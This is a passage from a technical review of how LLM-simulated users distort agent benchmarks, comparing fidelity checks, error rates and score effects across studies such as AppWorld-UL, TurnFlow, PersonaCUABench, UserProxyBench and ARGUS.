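When an agent's work can be redone, the user can also correct it afterwards. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) tested question-answering agents with a simulated user that could reject an answer and explain what it had meant. In one configuration, their own agent asked 1.00 questions per conversation instead of 1.94 and received 1.25 corrections, while its answer quality rose slightly, from 0.54 to 0.56 out of 1. Correcting the agent afterwards would work less well for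 actions that are hard to undo, such as sending a payment to the wrong friend.

### Questions that a person could have answered

Premature disclosure and all the cases so far make the simulated score too high, but gaps in the record can make it too low. Suppose the agent in the ticket task asks which of two payment apps Theo uses, and the record doesn't cover this. A real Jordan Avery would probably know or could text Theo, but a simulated user under a closed-world rule has to say it doesn't know.

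The effect on the score depends on the success check. If the check requires one particular app, the agent has to guess. With c = 0.90 and an even chance of picking either app, its success rate is 0.45. With a person who gives the right answer nine times out of ten, it would be 0.81. The τ-bench tasks that don't specify which credit card to use can have this effect. If the check accepts either app, the agent can safely pick one. But a careful agent may decline to send money without an answer, or run out of turns trying to get one, and so fail a task that a careless agent passes.

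Designers often treat a gap in the record as the absence of a preference. The simulated user in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) says "I don't know" when its profile has no answer, on the explicit assumption that the user has no specific preference. The one in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) replies "Please proceed with your best judgment". Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have their simulated user say "That is irrelevant", which is false if the question was relevant and the record was incomplete.

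The stated aim of *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* is to control what information the agent receives, not to imitate real users. That is reasonable for comparing how models handle ambiguity, but the resulting success rate does not estimate success with people. The simulated user's reply can even raise the score, because it gives the agent a permission that a real customer might have withheld. If the check ignores the missing detail, the agent passes no matter what it chooses.

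A simulated user can also judge an agent's final answer too strictly. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had people read 89 conversations and judge whether the agent's last answer would have satisfied them. The simulated user had rejected 18 of these answers, but people would have accepted ten of those. Several of the ten conflicted with the written intent, so the simulated user was following its record when it rejected them, and people were more lenient.

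### When a question is worth asking

Decision theory gives a rule for when an agent should ask. The value of information is the improvement the agent can expect from acting after it hears the answer instead of acting now. Pranav M R and colleagues write it as

V(a | h) = E_o[ max_y E[U(y) | h, a, o] ] − max_y E[U(y) | h]

Here h is the conversation so far, a is the question, o is the user's answer, y is what the agent delivers, and U is its value to the user. The first term is the best result the agent can expect once it has the answer, averaged over the possible answers. The second is the best it can expect without asking. The agent should ask if the difference outweighs the burden of asking, such as the user's time.

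In another illustrative version of the ticket task, the agent believes there is a 0.6 probability that Theo paid and a 0.4 probability that Maya did. It scores 1 for paying the right friend and 0 for paying the wrong one. If it acts now, it pays Theo and has an expected score of 0.6. If the user's answers are always right, asking raises the expected score to 1, a gain of 0.4. If the user names the wrong friend one time in ten, the gain is 0.3. If answers are right only 60% of the time, asking adds nothing, because the agent would do just as well by paying Theo without asking.

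If the penalty for asking is 0.35, the agent should therefore question a perfect simulated user but not a customer who is right 90% of the time. Developers who tune an agent against error-free answers may produce one that questions people too often. If the simulated user says "I don't know" half the time and is otherwise right, the question is worth only 0.2, so tuning against a record with many gaps may produce an agent that asks too rarely.

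Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that, not counting any penalty for asking, an answer can't lower the expected result of an agent that updates its beliefs correctly and picks the best of a fixed set of actions. Such an agent could always ignore the answer and do as well as before. In the c·rⁿ model, every extra question lowers the success rate because the agents treat every answer as true. In the payment example with r = 0.5, an agent that follows every answer pays the right friend 50% of the time. One that accounts for how unreliable the answers are sends the money to Theo and is right 60% of the time. With a simulated user that is always right, both agents would score the same.

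Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built an agent called REVOIR to apply the rule. It lists several things the user might mean, gives each a weight, simulates the user's answer in each case and estimates how well it could then act. It subtracts a penalty for long messages and asks only if the result is higher than its estimate for acting at once. In simulated household tasks with hidden user preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users' preferences. An earlier model, fine-tuned to ask questions, satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

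They also tested REVOIR on ambiguous questions with a simulated user that sometimes gave unhelpful replies like "I don't remember exactly," and raised the share of such replies from 20% to 90%. The answers from REVOIR and from a variant that asks in order to reduce its uncertainty stayed about as good, but agents that used ordinary prompted reasoning gave noticeably worse answers. The same unhelpful user can thus hurt some agents more than others, as in the example of A and B. The test didn't include confident but wrong replies from the user, which would probably do more harm because the agent can't recognise them.

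### Simulated users that know too much

A record limits which task facts a simulated user may state, but the language model playing the user still has its general knowledge. The telecom customer in τ²-bench may immediately understand what reseating a SIM card means, while many real callers would need an explanation. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a corresponding problem in education, where a highly capable model has to play someone who knows only part of the subject, and calls it the competence paradox. The paper recommends that designers specify what the simulated learner knows.

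*The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* (Ma, Wanyan and colleagues, 2026) measured this in simulated web searchers. Eight models wrote 77,004 queries from short descriptions of what a person wanted to find out. One description was about a friend worried about mad cow disease after a trip to Britain. A person might search for "mad cow disease symptoms in humans", but a model added "variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob", a term the searcher would be more likely to learn from the results. The researchers flagged terms in the models' queries that appeared in relevant documents but not in the description or in any query people had written for the same topic. These made up 7.40% of the meaningful terms and occurred in 97 of the 100 topics.

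Human annotators checked 220 flagged cases and judged that 45.5% of the terms would have required research. Most of the others were terms that people might know but would be unlikely to use in a first search. An instruction to avoid unsupported terms reduced the share of queries with a flagged term from 33.5% to 20.7%. Language models were poor judges of which terms needed research. They classed as common knowledge 16–32% of the terms that people said needed it.

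The density of flagged terms had little effect on overall scores, explaining less than 2% of the variation in search quality, although removing the terms from queries that contained them made the results worse. Simulated queries also scored lower than human ones on a standard measure of search quality, partly because they retrieved relevant documents that nobody had rated. Excess knowledge therefore makes simulated users less realistic, but it doesn't always inflate the score.

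It had a much larger effect in a reading test. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) compared simulated pupils with 2,359 Norwegian children in grades 4 to 6. In the half of the sample used for comparison, the children answered 68.7% of the questions correctly. Six language models told to answer like a typical fifth-grader, who "may not always answer correctly", scored between 95.6% and 98.5%. The newer and more capable models tended to be the least realistic.

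Balog and Bakken then limited what the simulated pupil could remember. The model read the text once and noted up to four facts, and the program removed the text before the model answered the questions. With Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, this cut the gap between the simulated pupils' average score and the children's from 28.5 percentage points to 3.1. They also randomly turned correct answers into wrong ones until the average matched the children's, which is like setting r to a realistic value in the c·rⁿ model. This corrected the average, but the correlation between how hard each question was for the simulated pupils and for the children was close to zero. With the memory limit, the correlation was 0.30, compared with 0.90 between two groups of real children.

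## Checks of simulated answers against the record

The distortions described so far can occur even when the simulated user gets every fact right. To find out how often it gets one wrong, someone has to compare its answers with the record. The checks of iPrefBench and Thinkingbox found faults in about 3% and 6% of replies, respectively. Other benchmark teams have published rates from 1% to 78%, but they gave their simulated users different rules and counted different things as faults.

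### Strict rules and few errors

In *AppWorld-UL*, Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 516 everyday tasks in simulated versions of nine apps, such as Amazon and Spotify. They started from tasks that an agent could complete alone and created a gap in each, for instance by deleting a detail from the instruction. They put the missing detail in the record as a question paired with its answer. In one task, the user wants to email a workout note to a friend but has two such notes. The recorded question is which note to attach, and the answer is the one about workout motivation.

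A language model, GPT-5.5 by default, plays the user. Before replying, it must write down which pair the agent's question matches. If none matches, it replies with a stock sentence that tells the agent to find or decide the answer itself, ask something else, or give more details.

The researchers read 312 replies from the runs of one agent, which also used GPT-5.5, and judged whether a person with the same record would have replied similarly. They found four wrong replies (1.3%). For this agent and these tasks, the true rate is probably between about 0.4% and 3%. The check covered only tasks with a single type of gap. Another 210 tasks combine two or three types, and some of their records contain deliberate mistakes. In one of these tasks, the simulated user tells the agent to return everything from its last 32 orders, then corrects the number to four when the agent reports that there are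 fewer than 32. The first answer is faithful to the record, even though the number is wrong.

Many of the 312 replies were probably easy to get right. Depending on the type of task, only 42% to 69% of this agent's questions matched an entry in the record, and the correct reply to the rest was the stock sentence, which contains no facts. Chen, Trivedi and colleagues also score agents on whether they asked every question in the record, using the simulated user's own note of the matching pair as evidence. A wrong match could therefore both mislead the agent and distort its score.

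Simulated users can also follow much longer records accurately. *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) turns 500 real software problems from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, into conversations. The coding agent sees only a vague opening request, while the simulated user, played by Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B, has the full text of the problem report. The simulated user is not allowed to invent error messages or claim to have run code, because it can only chat with the agent.

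After drafting a reply, the same model checks it for eleven kinds of violation, such as oversharing, inventing facts or agreeing about code it hasn't seen, and rewrites the reply if it finds one. Human annotators read 120 dialogues and marked whether each message was faithful to the report, pursued the user's goal and respected the limits on what the user could do. They found no fault in 99.1% of the messages and in 117 of the 120 dialogues (97.5%).

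Without the revision step, only 84.1% of messages and 82.5% of dialogues were faultless. Revision slightly raised the share of messages that were faithful to the report, from 97.8% to 99.7%. It had a larger effect on the share that stayed on goal, which rose from 89.7% to 99.7%, and the share that respected the user's limits, which rose from 92.2% to 99.7%.

### When the simulated user also steers the conversation

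Some simulated users must raise facts at the right time as well as answer questions, and they can spoil a test by leaving a fact out. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested AI assistants in 490 scenarios in which the user's requirements build up over several turns and the final request contains a trap. In one, a user planning a week of work communications has a live call due at 4:30 pm on a day when they leave the office at 4:15. A good assistant should notice the conflict when it writes the final plan, but it can only do so if the simulated user has mentioned both times.

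The researchers compared three ways of controlling what the simulated user discloses, using the same 40 scenarios and the same language models:

- With the prompt-only method, the model playing the user received the whole scenario and decided for itself what to reveal and when.
- With preassigned actions, it followed instructions for each turn that the designers had fixed in advance.
- With BRIDGE, the method the researchers propose, a model first interprets the assistant's latest reply. Fixed rules then choose the user's next move, such as correcting a mistake or supplying a fact, and a model puts it into words.

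Human readers passed a conversation only if the simulated user disclosed the critical facts correctly, made the final request at the right point, and did not solve the problem itself, contradict itself or change the premises. The prompt-only user passed in 3 of the 40 scenarios, the user with preassigned actions in 14, and BRIDGE in 35.

In the office scenario, the user with preassigned actions asked for the weekly plan without mentioning the 4:15 departure. Everything it said could have been true, but the omission left the assistant unable to detect the conflict. In another scenario, a parent is looking for a children's camp that costs at most 500 yuan and doesn't clash with a swimming lesson. The prompt-only user moved the lesson, raised the budget and chose a camp that the record ruled out. Real parents do this too, but these changes removed the conflict that the scenario was supposed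 to test.

The pass rate of 3 in 40 matters because many benchmarks, including τ-bench, control the simulated user mainly through its prompt. It is better evidence that prompts control timing poorly than that prompted users generally get their facts wrong. The TurnFlow scenarios depend unusually heavily on the order in which the user reveals facts, and the criterion rewards the behaviour that BRIDGE was built to enforce.

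*VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) reports similar departures in simulated phone calls to an energy company. The caller is a voice model with two to four requests about bills and payments. In 305 of 4,200 calls (7.3%), the caller departed from its instructions, for example by skipping a request, supplying a figure it should have asked for, or hanging up while waiting. The researchers removed these calls from the results, along with 97 affected by grading errors or lost connections to the testing platform.

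Only 36 of the 402 removed calls (9%) had passed, compared with 29.1% of the remaining calls. This suggests that callers who depart from their brief usually make an agent look worse, although the lost connections also contribute to the low pass rate. The removals raised the completion rate only from 27.2% to 29.1%, but the number removed varied widely by agent, from 10 to 90 of each agent's 300 calls. The slowest agent lost the fewest calls, so callers' impatience with slow replies can't be the main reason for the variation.

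### When the simulated user may improvise

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gave the simulated user more freedom. GPT-5.6-terra asked for 74 web tasks, such as hiring a freelancer or finding a place to stay, in the words of different people, including retirees and students. The simulated user had the original task instruction and a profile of 37 attributes, such as frugality, patience and technical skill. If the instruction didn't settle a question, it answered as the person in the profile plausibly would.

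The nine agents asked 609 questions. According to a judging model, 78% of the answers added details absent from the task, and 9% conflicted with it. Runs with a conflicting answer scored 0.14 for task completion, compared with 0.29 for the others. The 0.29 apparently covers only runs in which the agent asked a question, since the average for all runs with personas was 0.441.

The conflicting answers may not account for the whole difference, because agents ask more often on tasks that are hard for them anyway. But such answers can make an agent fail. In one task, an agent asked which year the user meant. All four personas answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and all four runs failed. When the agent received the original instruction instead, it asked nothing and passed.

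Li, Cao and colleagues also directly tested the effect of asking questions. They reran the tasks with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and required it to ask at least one question before acting, even when it had the complete original instruction. On the 36 tasks that required an action such as a booking, the completion rate with the original instruction fell from 0.583 to 0.472. Five tasks changed from pass to fail and one from fail to pass.

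In all five new failures, the simulated user added a constraint, such as the wrong year or a request to confirm by message before hiring, and the agent obeyed and submitted nothing. The simulated user had no personal profile in these runs, so permission to improvise was enough to produce the additions. With only 36 tasks, the 95% interval for the drop just reaches zero, but the five failures show that an unnecessary question can make an agent fail a task it would otherwise have passed.

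### Why the rates differ so widely

| Benchmark | Who judged | What they judged | What counted as a fault | Share with a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld-UL | The researchers | 312 answers | A reply unlike that of a person with the same record | 1.3% |
| iPrefBench | The researchers | 89 answers | Unsupported, incomplete or excess information, or a false denial | 3.4% |
| Thinkingbox | Two language models | 19,390 replies | A contradiction or an unsupported claim that could affect the task | 6.3% |
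| Dialogue-SWEBench, with revision | Human annotators | 120 dialogues | An unfaithful message, or one that strayed from the goal or the user's limits | 0.9% of messages, 2.5% of dialogues |
| TurnFlow, with BRIDGE | Human readers | 40 conversations | A wrong or missing critical fact, a misplaced final request or a spoiled premise | 12.5% |
| VAmoS | The researchers | 4,200 calls | A departure from the caller's brief | 7.3% |
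| PersonaCUABench | One language model | Answers to 609 questions | An added detail, or a conflict with the task | 78% added, 9% conflicted |

How a check treats added details makes the largest difference. Suppose a simulated user with a frugal persona tells the agent not to spend more than $40, but the task gives no limit. In iPrefBench this would be an error, but in PersonaCUABench it is intended. A strict closed-world check would probably reject most of the 78% of answers that added something, while a check for contradictions alone would reject 9%.

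The PersonaCUABench judge also checked whether personas contradicted their profiles and found at least one contradiction in 11.1% of the runs with personas. About half of these contradictions came from expert personas who asked for a brief answer although their profile called for every detail. The contradictions had almost no effect on the average loss in task completion, which was 0.248 with the affected runs and 0.249 without them. By contrast, a single wrong year was enough to make an agent fail.

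Benchmarks also differ on whether a simulated user may answer only some of the agent's questions. In Dialogue-SWEBench, it may skip some if the agent sends too many at once. In one dialogue, GPT-5, as the agent, sent a long list of questions and the simulated user answered only two. GPT-5 never followed up on an unanswered question about how the program should handle bad input, and its fix ignored such input instead of reporting an error. The simulated user had followed its instructions, but its reply would have been a fault under iPrefBench's criterion.

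A simulated user has less need to invent answers when its record is fuller. King and Flanigan used problem reports that earlier annotators had judged complete enough for the problem to be solved. The records in AppWorld-UL are short, but the researchers ran a solution program for every task to confirm that the stored answers were sufficient. In PersonaCUABench, 23% of the agents' questions had nothing to do with the task's requirements, so the instruction was unlikely to contain an answer.

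Gaps in the record can't explain most of the additions, however. The other 77% of questions did concern a requirement, and 78% of all answers added something, so at least 55% of all answers added details even though the question was about a requirement. The more likely cause is that the simulated user was allowed to improvise. ClarEval's program, by contrast, picks from stored replies, so ClarEval only had to test whether it picked the right one.

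The result of a check also depends on who judges the answers. In the Thinkingbox audit, human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flagged replies they read. Researchers who check their own benchmark may be too lenient, since they know what each record was supposed to mean. In PersonaCUABench, GPT-5.6-terra both played the user and judged the answers. Two people checked some of its other labels, including whether the simulated user had raised a given requirement. They agreed with it in 88% and 85% of cases, but most requirements had been raised, so agreement by chance was likely. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.47 and 0.20.

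As in Thinkingbox, the rate of conflicting answers varies with the agent. In PersonaCUABench, 5% of the answers to GPT-6 Astra conflicted with the task, compared with 13% of those to Claude Opus 5.5. Both agents asked more than 100 questions, and the same model played the user for both. A rate measured with one agent, like the 1.3% in AppWorld-UL, may therefore not hold for other agents on the same leaderboard.

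### How small error rates grow

Some of the figures in the table refer to single answers and others to whole conversations, which give errors more chances to occur. If faults are independent, as in the c·rⁿ model, and each answer is faulty with probability e, the chance that a conversation with n answers contains no fault is

(1 − e)ⁿ

The following table applies this formula to four of the rates above.

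| Faulty answers | No fault in 5 answers | No fault in 10 answers | No fault in 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% (Dialogue-SWEBench, with revision) | 96% | 91% | 83% |
| 1.3% (AppWorld-UL) | 94% | 88% | 77% |
| 3.4% (iPrefBench) | 84% | 71% | 50% |
| 9% (PersonaCUABench, conflicts only) | 62% | 39% | 15% |

TurnFlow conversations average 9.1 turns, so by the same formula, a fault in 12.5% of conversations corresponds to a fault in about 1.5% of turns. That is close to the rate in AppWorld-UL, but the comparison is rough because an omission doesn't belong to any single turn.

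Repeated runs also raise the risk of a faulty answer. If a task takes five answers and a tester runs it four times for τ-bench's pass^k measure, the simulated user gives 20 answers. At AppWorld-UL's error rate, 23% of such tasks would include at least one faulty answer, and the agent could lose credit for a task it would otherwise have solved every time.

Agents that ask more questions are more likely to receive a faulty answer. In one set-up in Dialogue-SWEBench, GPT-5 averaged 17.1 turns per problem and the smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 4.5, while both solved about 54% of the problems. At a fault rate of 0.9% per message, GPT-5 would receive a faulty message in about 14% of its dialogues and GPT-5-mini in about 4%. The difference is small here, but with a less reliable simulated user it could outweigh what an agent gains by asking.

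Real faults are not independent, however. Without the revision step, 15.9% of the messages in Dialogue-SWEBench were faulty. If these had been spread at random, even a three-message dialogue would have had only a 59% chance of being faultless, yet 82.5% of dialogues were faultless. The faults were therefore concentrated in a small share of the dialogues, possibly because later replies build on an invented fact. The formula then overstates how many conversations contain a fault, but each faulty conversation may contain several faults.

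Conversation length matters less when agents rarely ask anything. In PersonaCUABench, agents asked fewer than one question for every four runs, so faulty answers can have had only a limited effect on the average score, even though they did serious damage in individual runs.

### Obedience to the record and resemblance to people

All these checks assume that the designers' record is correct. If the record is faulty, a simulated user can follow it perfectly and still make the test invalid. When three annotators reviewed 100 TurnFlow scenarios, they accepted 87 as having plausible constraints, a final challenge that followed from the earlier facts, and valid scoring criteria.

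The criterion in AppWorld-UL refers to how a person would respond, but this imagined person has the record to work from, which a real user doesn't. Chen, Li and colleagues separately tried to assess realism by having three annotators rate 40 BRIDGE conversations, which averaged 4.4 out of 5 for naturalness and 4.6 for coherence. The researchers acknowledge that these ratings don't show that BRIDGE reproduces the full range of real users' behaviour. Conversations can all look plausible even if none of the simulated users is confused, angry or inconsistent.

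A perfect result would show that the simulated user's answers match its record, but real people would often fail this check. In the product study by Zou and colleagues, 12% to 17% of participants' answers were wrong. A simulated user with that error rate would resemble those participants more closely than the one in AppWorld-UL does, but it would make about ten times as many errors in the check.

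## Experiments that change the simulated user and keep the agent fixed

To measure how much a simulated user's mistakes change an agent's score, researchers can run the same agent on the same tasks and change only the simulated user. This is more direct than checking transcripts, which counts the mistakes but usually doesn't measure their effect on the score. If the score changes by more than it does between repeat runs with the same simulated user, the change of simulated user must be the cause.

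### One agent, seven simulated users

*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) ran GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 tasks from the τ-bench family (114 each in telecom and retail, 97 in banking and 50 in airline). It ran every task once with each of seven language models playing the user. All seven had the same records and the same instruction to wait until the agent asked for a specific piece of information.

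| Model playing the user | Agent's mean reward | User Fidelity Score | User Fidelity Score in telecom | Cost per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.796 | 0.864 | 0.711 | $0.056 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.784 | 0.778 | 0.474 | $0.184 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.779 | 0.612 | 0.254 | $0.025 |
| Gemma 31B | 0.737 | 0.845 | 0.781 | $0.018 |
| Gemma 26B | 0.720 | 0.759 | 0.588 | $0.015 |
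| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.720 | 0.752 | 0.737 | $0.006 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.644 | 0.599 | 0.325 | $0.014 |

Mean reward, the agent's success rate averaged over the four domains, ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 across the seven simulated users. This spread is wider than the nine points that Seshadri and colleagues (2026) found across user models. With one run per task, chance alone would typically produce a spread of at most about 0.06 among seven equally good simulated users, so most of the difference is real. Much of it comes from GPT-5.4-mini. The other six span only 0.076, which is weak evidence that they affect the average differently.

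The spread was much larger in retail, where the agent's success rate ranged from 0.588 to 0.886, than in banking, where it ranged from 0.412 to 0.458. The agent failed more than half of the banking tasks whichever model played the user, presumably because the tasks themselves were too hard for it.

To score the simulated users, Jain and Sandhu had Claude Opus 4.8 write four to eight pass-or-fail criteria for each task. Each criterion had to quote the part of the user's instructions that it came from. GPT-5.6-Sol reviewed the criteria, and Claude Opus 4.8 then applied them without knowing which model had played the user. The User Fidelity Score (UFS) is the share of conversations in which the simulated user passed every criterion that applied:

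UFS = (1/N) Σᵢ Πⱼ 1{cᵢⱼ passes}

Here N is the number of conversations and cᵢⱼ is criterion j for conversation i. Each term in the product is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so a conversation that fails any criterion scores 0. This standard is strict because tasks have 5.7 criteria on average.

A model's price is a poor guide to its fidelity, and so is the agent's success with it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost about ten times as much as Gemma 31B but followed its instructions less often. The agent did better with Qwen3.6-35B than with Gemma 31B, although Qwen3.6-35B had a far lower fidelity score.

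The simulated user broke at least one of its instructions in 24.4% of the conversations in which the agent succeeded. In one telecom conversation, Gemma 26B told the agent that it was turning off airplane mode but never ran the tool that does so, and the agent passed even though airplane mode stayed on.

### The commonest fault and its effect

Premature disclosure was the most common fault, with 480 cases. Jain and Sandhu estimated its effect by comparing the agent's pass rate in conversations with and without it, separately for each simulated user in each domain. On average, the pass rate was only 0.043 lower with premature disclosure. The median difference was positive (+0.033), and the direction varied across comparisons.

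By contrast, the pass rate was 0.515 lower in the 134 cases where the simulated user departed from its goal. These departures include hanging up early and accepting an outcome that the instructions forbid, as Ivan Hernandez would if he agreed to a refund on his credit card. These comparisons don't prove cause and effect, because a simulated user may be more likely to give up when the agent is already doing badly.

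Premature disclosure hardly changed the pass rate, but in successful conversations the agent made on average 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions when the user had disclosed too much. The direction of the difference was the same for all seven simulated users.

The figures depend on a model acting as judge, which missed some faults. For 658 telecom conversations, Jain and Sandhu could check directly whether the simulated user had carried out every required action on its phone. In 54 of them it had not, yet the judge passed it on every criterion in 23 of those 54. The researchers don't know how often the judge reported a fault where there was none, since one author checked only ten tasks in full and another 50 criteria and judgments. The 24.4% could therefore be too low or too high.

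### Why a score can stay the same when the test has changed

One simulated caller opened with "I'm John Smith, by the way. My number is 555-123-2002." A good agent would have asked for the name and number anyway, so volunteering them doesn't change its score or the final state of the database or phone. But an agent that would have forgotten to ask now passes too.

Suppose a strong agent asks for the information it needs in 98% of tasks and a weak one in 70%, and both complete 90% of tasks once they have it. If the simulated user waits for questions, the strong agent completes 88% of tasks and the weak one 63%. If the simulated user volunteers everything, both complete 90%. The strong agent's score rises by only two points, but the 25-point gap between the agents disappears. Since Jain and Sandhu tested only GPT-5.5, the small average effect they found may not hold for agents that are worse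 at asking.

Two other studies measured more directly what happens when an agent doesn't have to ask. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, told the simulated user to give all its information in the first message. The success rate of a small agent, Qwen3-8B, rose only from 15.4% to 18% on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks. The agent failed more than four tasks in five even with all of the user's information, so missing information can't have been the main cause of its failures.

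*Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect for agents that repaired software from a vague summary of the fault. Scores measured how closely a repair resembled the correct one. When the researchers put the full description in the agent's prompt, including the file and function to change, DeepSeek-V3.2's score rose from 0.135 to 0.387 and GPT-5-mini's from 0.031 to 0.329. The effect of premature disclosure on a score thus depends on whether the agent can use the information and would not have obtained it otherwise.

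### Giving the simulated user a stack of goals

In *ARGUS*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to make simulated users more reliable by bringing back the agenda from the simulators of the 2000s. Before the conversation, GPT-5.1 converts the written scenario into a customer profile and a list of tasks. A program stores the tasks in a stack, with the first task on top.

For example, a customer called Yusuf Rossi wants a thermostat that works with Google Home. He also wants to exchange a keyboard for one that is clicky, backlit and full size. If none meets all three requirements, he will accept one without a backlight. The program stores this fallback as a condition attached to the task.

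At each turn, the model playing the user first updates the stack, using four operations:

- *Push* adds something that the user has to deal with before the current task.
- *Pop* removes a task once it is finished.
- *Modify* changes a task when the agent's message makes one of its conditions true.
- *Wait* leaves the stack unchanged.

If the agent reports that no backlit keyboard is available, the model drops that requirement from the task. The thermostat stays on the stack, so the simulated user is less likely to omit it. In a separate call, a model then writes the reply from the updated stack.

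Zheng and colleagues compared ARGUS with five other methods for simulating users, including τ²-bench's standard prompt. They tested each method with six language models as the user and always used Qwen3-MoE-235B as the agent. On the same retail tasks, each run five times, the agent's success rate ranged from 32.6% to 64.4% depending on the simulated user. A published retail score for this agent would therefore mean little without a description of the simulated user.

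To score the simulated users' behaviour, a language model judged each conversation on 12 yes-or-no checks in four groups: faithfulness to the facts, adherence to the rules, progress towards the goal, and correct format. A conversation passes a group only if it passes every check in it. The behaviour score is the harmonic mean of the four pass rates:

CBS = 4 / (1/S_faith + 1/S_policy + 1/S_goal + 1/S_format)

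The harmonic mean gives extra weight to the weakest group. A simulated user with three pass rates of 0.95 and one of 0.35 scores 0.665, although its ordinary average is 0.80.

In retail, ARGUS raised the behaviour score and the agent's success rate for all six models. With Gemma3-27B as the user, the behaviour score rose from 68.1% with the standard prompt to 85.6%, and the agent's success rate from 32.6% to 53.8%. In airline, the behaviour score rose for all six models, but the agent's success rate fell for four of them. A more faithful user can raise the agent's success rate by making fewer mistakes that cause the agent to fail, or lower it by giving the agent fewer undeserved advantages. The airline results suggest that neither effect is always the larger one.

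The stack accounts for only part of the improvement. When Zheng and colleagues gave the standard simulated user the same structured list of goals and matching behavioural instructions, two models they tested in retail achieved about half of the improvement in both scores. Benchmark designers could therefore get a good deal of the improvement just by organising the record better, as the designers of τ²-bench did.

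The simulated user mattered most on retail tasks of medium difficulty. Replacing the standard prompt with ARGUS raised average success across the Qwen models from 47.6% to 66.0% on those tasks, but only from 77.1% to 79.0% on roughly the easiest quarter and from 35.0% to 37.8% on the hardest quarter. The agent passed most of the easy tasks anyway, and it failed most of the hardest ones even with a better user. The small spread in the banking domain of UserProxyBench fits this pattern.

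### Successes with a faulty user

Zheng and colleagues also measured the share of the agent's successes that came from conversations in which the simulated user had failed at least one of the 12 checks. This share was 33.6% with ARGUS and between 48.1% and 60.6% with the five other methods.

They call these cases illusory successes, but the agent may have earned many of them, since it might have passed without the fault, as with John Smith's phone number. Some faults can't have helped the agent, such as failing to write the exact word that ends the conversation. In retail, simulated users with the other methods broke this format rule in 11% to 14% of conversations. But the researchers also found many cases in which the simulated user made the task easier, for instance by revealing key information early or giving in when the agent struggled.

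The judge was Qwen3-MoE-235B, which was also the agent and one of the models playing the user. To check its judgments, five of the authors labelled 90 conversations. Chance-corrected agreement between the model and the human labels was 0.81 overall, but only 0.60 on whether the simulated user had broken a constraint, the check that covers premature disclosure. On whether the simulated user had followed its if-then rules, agreement was 0.50 between the model and the human labels, and only 0.46 among the human annotators themselves.

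A second judge, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, ranked pairs of methods in the same order as the first judge in 92% of comparisons. This agreement makes it likely that ARGUS is more faithful than the other methods, but the exact shares of illusory successes are much less certain. Those shares also aren't comparable with the 24.4% in UserProxyBench, which used different criteria, models and tasks.

### Users who are harder to question

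UserProxyBench and ARGUS each used a single agent, so they can't show whether changing the simulated user changes which agent scores highest. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation*, compared 12 companion agents, which are chatbots that people talk to for emotional support. People usually don't share their troubles just because they are asked, so the simulated users in this study disclose information depending on how the agent behaves.

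Each simulated user has a list of things it might say, sorted into surface facts, feelings and deep vulnerabilities. A gate with five levels determines which of these it may reveal. The gate starts at "opening" and can rise through "asked or natural", "felt heard" and "felt safe" to "earned deep trust". The simulated user may talk about feelings once the gate reaches "felt heard". It may reveal deep vulnerabilities only at the highest level, and even then it doesn't have to.

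The agent raises the gate to "felt heard" by accurately reflecting what the user has said. To reach "felt safe", it has to do this for at least two exchanges in a row. A judgmental reply lowers the gate by one level and makes the user guarded about the subject. A bland reply lowers the gate to "asked or natural" if it was higher. From the top level, a bland reply therefore lowers the gate by three levels and a judgmental reply by only one, which seems an odd model of how people react.

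Liu and colleagues generated conversations under these rules and used them, together with real conversations, to train models to play the user. They ran the 12 agents with 100 personas in each of seven set-ups. When they repeated the reference set-up with a new random seed, no agent moved by more than one place in the ranking. When they removed information about each item's gate from the training data, at least one agent moved by three places, but no agent's score changed detectably. The evidence that the ranking really changed is limited, because they estimated normal variation from only one repeat.

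By contrast, prompting GPT-5.1 to act as the simulated user raised every agent's score by 0.521 points but moved no agent more than two places in the ranking. Someone who checked only the ranking would have accepted this simulated user, but scores obtained with it would not be comparable with earlier ones. Updating the model behind a benchmark's simulated user can therefore make all agents appear to improve.

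### Users who answer only simple questions

Ma and colleagues made their simulated users difficult with a few lines of instructions. One persona, the amateur, answers only very simple and general questions and replies "I don't know" to anything that requires professional knowledge. The other personas answer only multiple-choice questions, refuse messages with more than one question, or expect the agent to ask at least three questions. The agent is told which kind of user it has, which makes the test easier than dealing with a real customer.

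The amateur's effect depended on what the agent needed to know. In the software repair tasks, agents that could ask questions in plain text averaged 0.019 with the amateur and 0.122 with the user who accepted one question at a time. In τ²-bench's airline tasks, the averages were almost equal, at 0.320 and 0.315. An amateur may be unable to describe a software fault in technical terms but can still say which flight to cancel.

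Unlike a reply to an out-of-record question, the amateur's "I don't know" often withholds an answer that is in the record, because the persona's instructions don't allow the simulated user to give it. Such a reply contradicts the record but follows the instructions, so a check of record fidelity needs to account for both.

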